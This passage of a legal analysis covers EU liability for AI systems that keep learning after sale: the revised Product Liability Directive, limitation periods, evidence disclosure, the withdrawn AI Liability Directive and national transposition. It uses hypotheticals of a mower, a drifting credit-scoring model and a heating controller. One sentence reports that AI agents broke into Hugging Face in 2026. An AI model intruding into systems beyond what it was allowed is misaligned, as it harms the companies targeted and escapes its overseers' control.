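The AI Act has its own threshold for substantial modification of high-risk systems, those subject to its strictest safety duties. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check against the legal requirements, and if it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance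 and recorded them in the technical documentation, so merely foreseeing them is not enough.

That threshold does not apply directly to the mower. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, moved machinery to a group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 43 is not one of them. The threshold is still relevant to products such as toys and lifts.

### Ten years, or more

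Under Article 17, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. For the mower, the ten years end on 1 March 2037. The period is 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge, but a blade wound is unlikely to qualify. Under Article 16, the child also has only three years to start proceedings from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable party. National rules may suspend that limit, for instance while she is a minor.

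If learning substantially modified the mower in June 2031, a new ten-year period runs until June 2041. This makes no difference to the child hurt in July 2031, but it would determine whether another child hurt in 2038 could still claim. Article 17 starts the new period when someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service, and nobody does either with a mower that has been in the same garden for years. Recital 40 fills the gap by treating the product as made available when the modification occurs. The new period therefore depends largely on a recital, which cannot override the article. The modification is also hard to date, because learning rarely happens all at once. If the mower's braking deteriorated over four autumns, a court would have to decide when the change became substantial.

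Izquierdo Grau criticises the ten-year limit as too static for products that keep changing. He points out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, while liability may end long before. He proposes reading Article 17 together with Article 7(2)(e), so that the period begins when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. This would solve the problem, but it contradicts the Directive's text, under which the period starts when the product reaches the market. And if being able to send updates counts as control, the period might not begin for decades. He concedes that ten years may be long enough, since technology soon becomes obsolete and a fixed limit helps manufacturers to insure themselves.

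ELI proposed a different solution, which lawmakers did not adopt. As Izquierdo Grau describes it, the ten-year limit would not have applied to damage caused by machine learning unless the manufacturer proved that the defect was already in the product when it reached the market. To avoid liability after ten years, manufacturers would therefore have had to prove the opposite of what the later-defect defence requires them to prove.

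Recital 40 may also bring older products under the PLD. If learning substantially modifies a mower in 2028 that was sold in 2025, the mower would count as a new product made available in 2028, after the PLD's starting date. This is an inference from the text, which does not address the case. The manufacturer would reply that Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products already on the market, and that Recital 63 justifies this on grounds of legal certainty. The inference is stronger if a business has rebuilt and resold the mower than if the mower has only kept learning in its owner's garden.

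### Proving what the mower had learned

The mower may overwrite evidence of its earlier state every time it runs. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The court may also require the evidence to be presented in an understandable form, which matters because a judge can learn little from a file of model parameters.

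For a product that keeps learning, the most useful records are probably these:

- the software as sold, and copies of what the mower had learned at later dates, which show when the habit arose;
- sensor data and braking decisions from the day of the accident;
- the history of updates, including any that the owner did not install;
- the initial risk assessment, which shows what the manufacturer foresaw;
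- reports of similar behaviour by other mowers.

The presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence does not help when the records never existed. This problem is partly addressed by Recital 46, under which a court should presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to record information about its operation and it has no means of doing so. According to CEMA, the Machinery Regulation requires machines to store data each time safety software makes a decision. For the mower that nobody can update, the best evidence is probably the mower itself, which the family still has. The manufacturer can request access to it under Article 9(2), and the family would be wise to stop using it and not to reset it.

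A mower that drives over a child during ordinary use might also trigger the presumption for obvious malfunctions. Once the defect is established, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, such as a blade wound when a mower fails to brake. None of these presumptions establishes when the defect arose. That uncertainty harms a manufacturer relying on the later-defect defence, because it has to prove that the defect probably arose after sale. It probably also harms a claimant who relies on a substantial modification to gain more time before the expiry period ends.

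The 2026 amendments weaken the presumption based on breach of mandatory safety requirements by postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for machinery to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The mower reached the market in March 2027, so the child cannot base a presumption on requirements that did not yet exist. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise this gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, using the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record explaining why.

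The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap with its own requirements. Besides the duties that CEMA describes, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists self-evolving safety components based on machine learning among the products that an outside body must assess before sale. If the mower's manufacturer breached a requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the child can still rely on the presumption. Technical standards offer less help for now. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development.

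For products that remain fully under the AI Act, the delay can last well beyond 2028. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the duties apply, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Someone injured in 2033 by a newly sold lift of an old model, whose door sensor had learned to ignore small hands, might therefore have no breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties to prove.

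## What would the AI Liability Directive have added, and what applies without it?

The child hurt by the mower can claim under the PLD because she suffered a physical injury. A learning system can also do serious harm without physically injuring anyone. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system in January 2028 and uses it to decide small loans automatically. Every month the system adjusts itself to the latest repayment records. At first it treats applicants from all parts of the city alike. Then a few borrowers default in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, and the system lowers its scores for that district. The bank lends less there, so it collects few new records of people repaying, and the scores stay low. In 2029 the bank turns down a resident with a steady income and no debts. She borrows elsewhere and pays €3,000 more in interest.

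She has no claim under the PLD, because its list of harms includes neither purely financial loss nor discrimination. The learning factor cannot help her, since it bears only on whether a product is defective.

### Two directives for two kinds of claim

The Commission meant to deal with cases like hers in a second law, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), which it proposed together with the new PLD on 28 September 2022. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) describes the two as a package. The PLD would handle no-fault claims against manufacturers, and the AILD would make it easier to prove fault-based claims, which national law governs. People and companies can bring fault-based claims against anyone at fault, including a bank that merely uses an AI system, for any damage that national law compensates.

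In a fault-based claim, the injured person normally has to prove that someone acted wrongly and that this caused the damage. If the damage resulted from an AI system's output, the injured person may have to show how a particular mistake led to that output. The Commission feared that this would deter victims from claiming, and that member states would respond with different rules. It pointed to national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that already mentioned plans to clarify liability.

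The Commission chose a cautious remedy, consisting of a rule on disclosing evidence and a presumption about causation. It considered strict liability, which requires no fault, for particularly risky uses of AI, along with compulsory insurance, but postponed both to a review five years after the deadline for national laws implementing the directive. Most businesses that responded to its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also decided against making defendants prove that they were not at fault.

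### What the proposal would have eased

Article 3 would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. The AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the loan applicant could have used this rule. She could have used it even before suing, if the company or the bank had refused her request for the evidence and she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The PLD's disclosure rule helps only people who have already gone to court, so she couldn't use it to find out beforehand whether the bank or the software company made the mistake.

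After suing the bank, she would have had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from it before the court could order the software company to disclose it. The limits on disclosure were much the same as under the PLD. The court could also have ordered the defendant to preserve evidence, which is valuable when a system changes every month. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have tried to rebut this.

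Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions held:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, which the claimant had to prove unless the court presumed it under Article 3;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output;
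- the claimant proved that the output had caused the damage.

The presumption was therefore narrow. It covered the fault itself only where a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, and it did not cover the step from the output to the damage. In the Commission's example, someone uses a system outside its permitted area and the damage happens there, so the breach has probably influenced the output. A failure to file documents with an authority would not meet the second condition.

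Only breaches of certain AI Act requirements counted against the provider of a high-risk system. These concerned training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the duty to correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules. The court could not apply the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. People using AI privately were mostly exempt, and any defendant could rebut the presumption.

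### No rule on learning

The AILD had no equivalent of the learning factor, and none of its articles dealt specifically with systems that change after release. It would have covered such systems only through duties that continue during use, such as the provider's duty to take corrective action and the user's duty to monitor the system according to its instructions and suspend it where appropriate.

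The accuracy and robustness requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act fits the bank's case most closely. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is very nearly what happened in the applicant's district.

Suppose the instructions required the bank to compare approval rates between districts every three months, and it never did. The applicant would have had a fairly good case under the AILD, because the bank had breached a duty to monitor and regular checks would probably have revealed the falling scores. The court could then have presumed that the bank's failure influenced her score. The bank might have argued that the duty was not directly intended to prevent financial loss, but the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, including equality.

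Her case would have been much weaker if the bank had made every check and the software company had taken every precaution the law requires, and the system had still drifted. Nobody would have been at fault, and the AILD would not have created liability without fault. For an injury covered by the PLD, a court could still find the product defective.

In recital 15, the Commission also saw no need for the AILD to cover damage that a person caused after considering information or advice from an AI system. If a loan officer had read the score and then refused the loan, the bank could have argued that the AILD did not apply. That argument seems weak if the officer always followed the system's recommendation, but the recital did not address that situation.

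### What the applicant must prove now

Without the AILD, national tort law governs fault-based claims for harm caused by AI, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. In general, the applicant must prove that the bank or the software company was at fault, that she suffered a loss the law compensates, and that the fault caused it. To prove causation, she must show how missing checks led to her low score. The outcome may depend on where she lives. French tort law, for example, compensates purely financial loss more readily than German law does.

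Other EU law partly helps her. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in access to services. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that it did not discriminate. A similar rule applies to sex discrimination. A large gap in approval rates between comparable applicants from different districts would be strong evidence, but the bank holds the figures. Data protection law entitles her to information about an automated decision on her own application, but she may not learn from it how the system treated other applicants.

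She is therefore in a better position than some other victims. If the system had learned to mark down older applicants, the directives on race and sex would not shift the burden of proof. A company that lost money because of a faulty learning system could not use them either.

### The withdrawal

Parliament and the Council made little progress on the AILD while they negotiated the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024 to match the Act's final wording. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the file, planned a draft report for June 2025 and expected a plenary vote in February 2026. Since member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, it would probably not have applied to damage before 2028.

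On 11 February 2025, the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The annex to its work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), lists the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider a new proposal or a different approach. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the Official Journal published its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) on 6 October. On 3 December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

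The February list also included a 2008 proposal to extend equal treatment rules to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, which could have helped the older loan applicants. The October notice does not include that proposal.

It is unclear whether agreement on the AILD was out of reach. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which chaired it in early 2025, wanted to continue. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the announcement followed the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. The timing suggests that American pressure may have played a part, but does not prove that it decided the matter. The directive also faced opposition in Europe. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting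 it.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, argued that the AILD would have led to different rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reports that Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative MEP who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, rejected the whole text and welcomed its withdrawal.

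Virkkunen had a point, because the AILD left the definitions of fault and damage to national law and allowed member states to keep rules more favourable to claimants. But those differences remain without the directive, and national rules on disclosure and causation can now differ as well. The Commission itself warned in 2022 that doing nothing would fragment the law.

The argument that the AILD duplicated existing law is stronger for some victims than for others. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system can sue its manufacturer under the PLD without proving fault, so the AILD would mainly have helped with a claim against the hospital. The loan applicant has no claim under the PLD. The AI Act regulates the bank's scoring system, but its fines do not compensate her.

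Unlike some others on the centre-right, Axel Voss wanted to keep the proposal. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* describes a letter in which he and Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead the AI Act negotiations, asked the Commission to include an updated AILD in its next package to simplify digital law. They considered the directive an essential complement to the AI Act and the PLD.

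A third view is that Europe needs AI liability rules, but different ones from the AILD. In July 2025, Parliament published a study by Professor Andrea Bertolini, who found current law inadequate for complex, opaque and autonomous systems, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that he expected the withdrawal to fragment the law, yet considered the original AILD worse than no legislation. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* summarises his alternative, strict liability for high-risk AI. Strict liability has a clear advantage for learning systems, because a victim would not have to show that anyone should have noticed the drift. It would help the loan applicant only if the regime also covered financial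 loss or discrimination.

The dispute returned in Parliament's debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with an exploding phone charger, for which nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable. But the PLD already applies the same standard to both when they injure someone.

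But van Sparrentak also wants liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. The PLD leaves a gap here, because it does not make a manufacturer liable for a product that it has not yet placed on the market or put into service. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim under the PLD anyway. The AILD might have eased its claim under national law, though Hugging Face would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

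Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. Benifei had addressed that argument in an interview a few days before the debate. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports his argument that fines under the Act can punish a violation without compensating the victim. He added that fault and causation remain hard to prove, particularly when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. The loan applicant's case supports both points.

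Answering for the Commission, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that it had supported the AILD but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He pointed to the AI Act and the PLD as laws that already cover certain aspects of liability. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Virkkunen had taken a similar position the week before at a summit in Dublin, where she repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

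### National laws and the December deadline

The PLD also depends on national legislation, because member states must transpose it into their own law by 9 December 2026. By June 2026, only about a third of them had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Since a bill still has to pass through parliament, delays in several countries were likely.

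Germany's cabinet adopted a bill on 17 December 2025, and parliament was still considering it in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The bill would completely replace the 1989 product liability act, and A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives its planned starting date as 9 December 2026. Article 3 of the PLD forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, except where the directive allows them, so German courts must consider a product's ability to learn, however the act phrases this factor.

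If a state is late in transposing the PLD, its law implementing the 1985 directive stays in place for the time being. Suppose a heating controller that learns after deployment reaches the market there in January 2027 and scalds a tenant in March. She cannot rely on the PLD directly against a private manufacturer, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on private parties. She might be able to rely on it against a public body, such as a state hospital that makes its own devices.

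National courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording permits. This should be easy for the learning factor, because the old law already requires courts to consider all circumstances. It is much harder for the later-defect defence, because the old version has no exception for software that the manufacturer still controls, and a court can hardly add one against the clear words of a statute. Late transposition therefore disadvantages the tenant most if the controller was safe when sold and became dangerous through learning.

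A late law might apply retroactively to products marketed since 9 December. If it does not, the tenant may be able to claim compensation from the state under a principle the Court established in *Francovich* (1991). The Court later held that a complete failure to transpose a directive on time is a serious enough breach for the state to be liable. She would still have to show that she lost money because of the delay, which in practice means proving that she would have won under the PLD.

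The Commission can also act against states that miss the deadline. It first sends a letter of formal notice and gives the government two months to respond, as it did over other directives in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Such proceedings may speed up the legislation, but the tenant receives no compensation from them.
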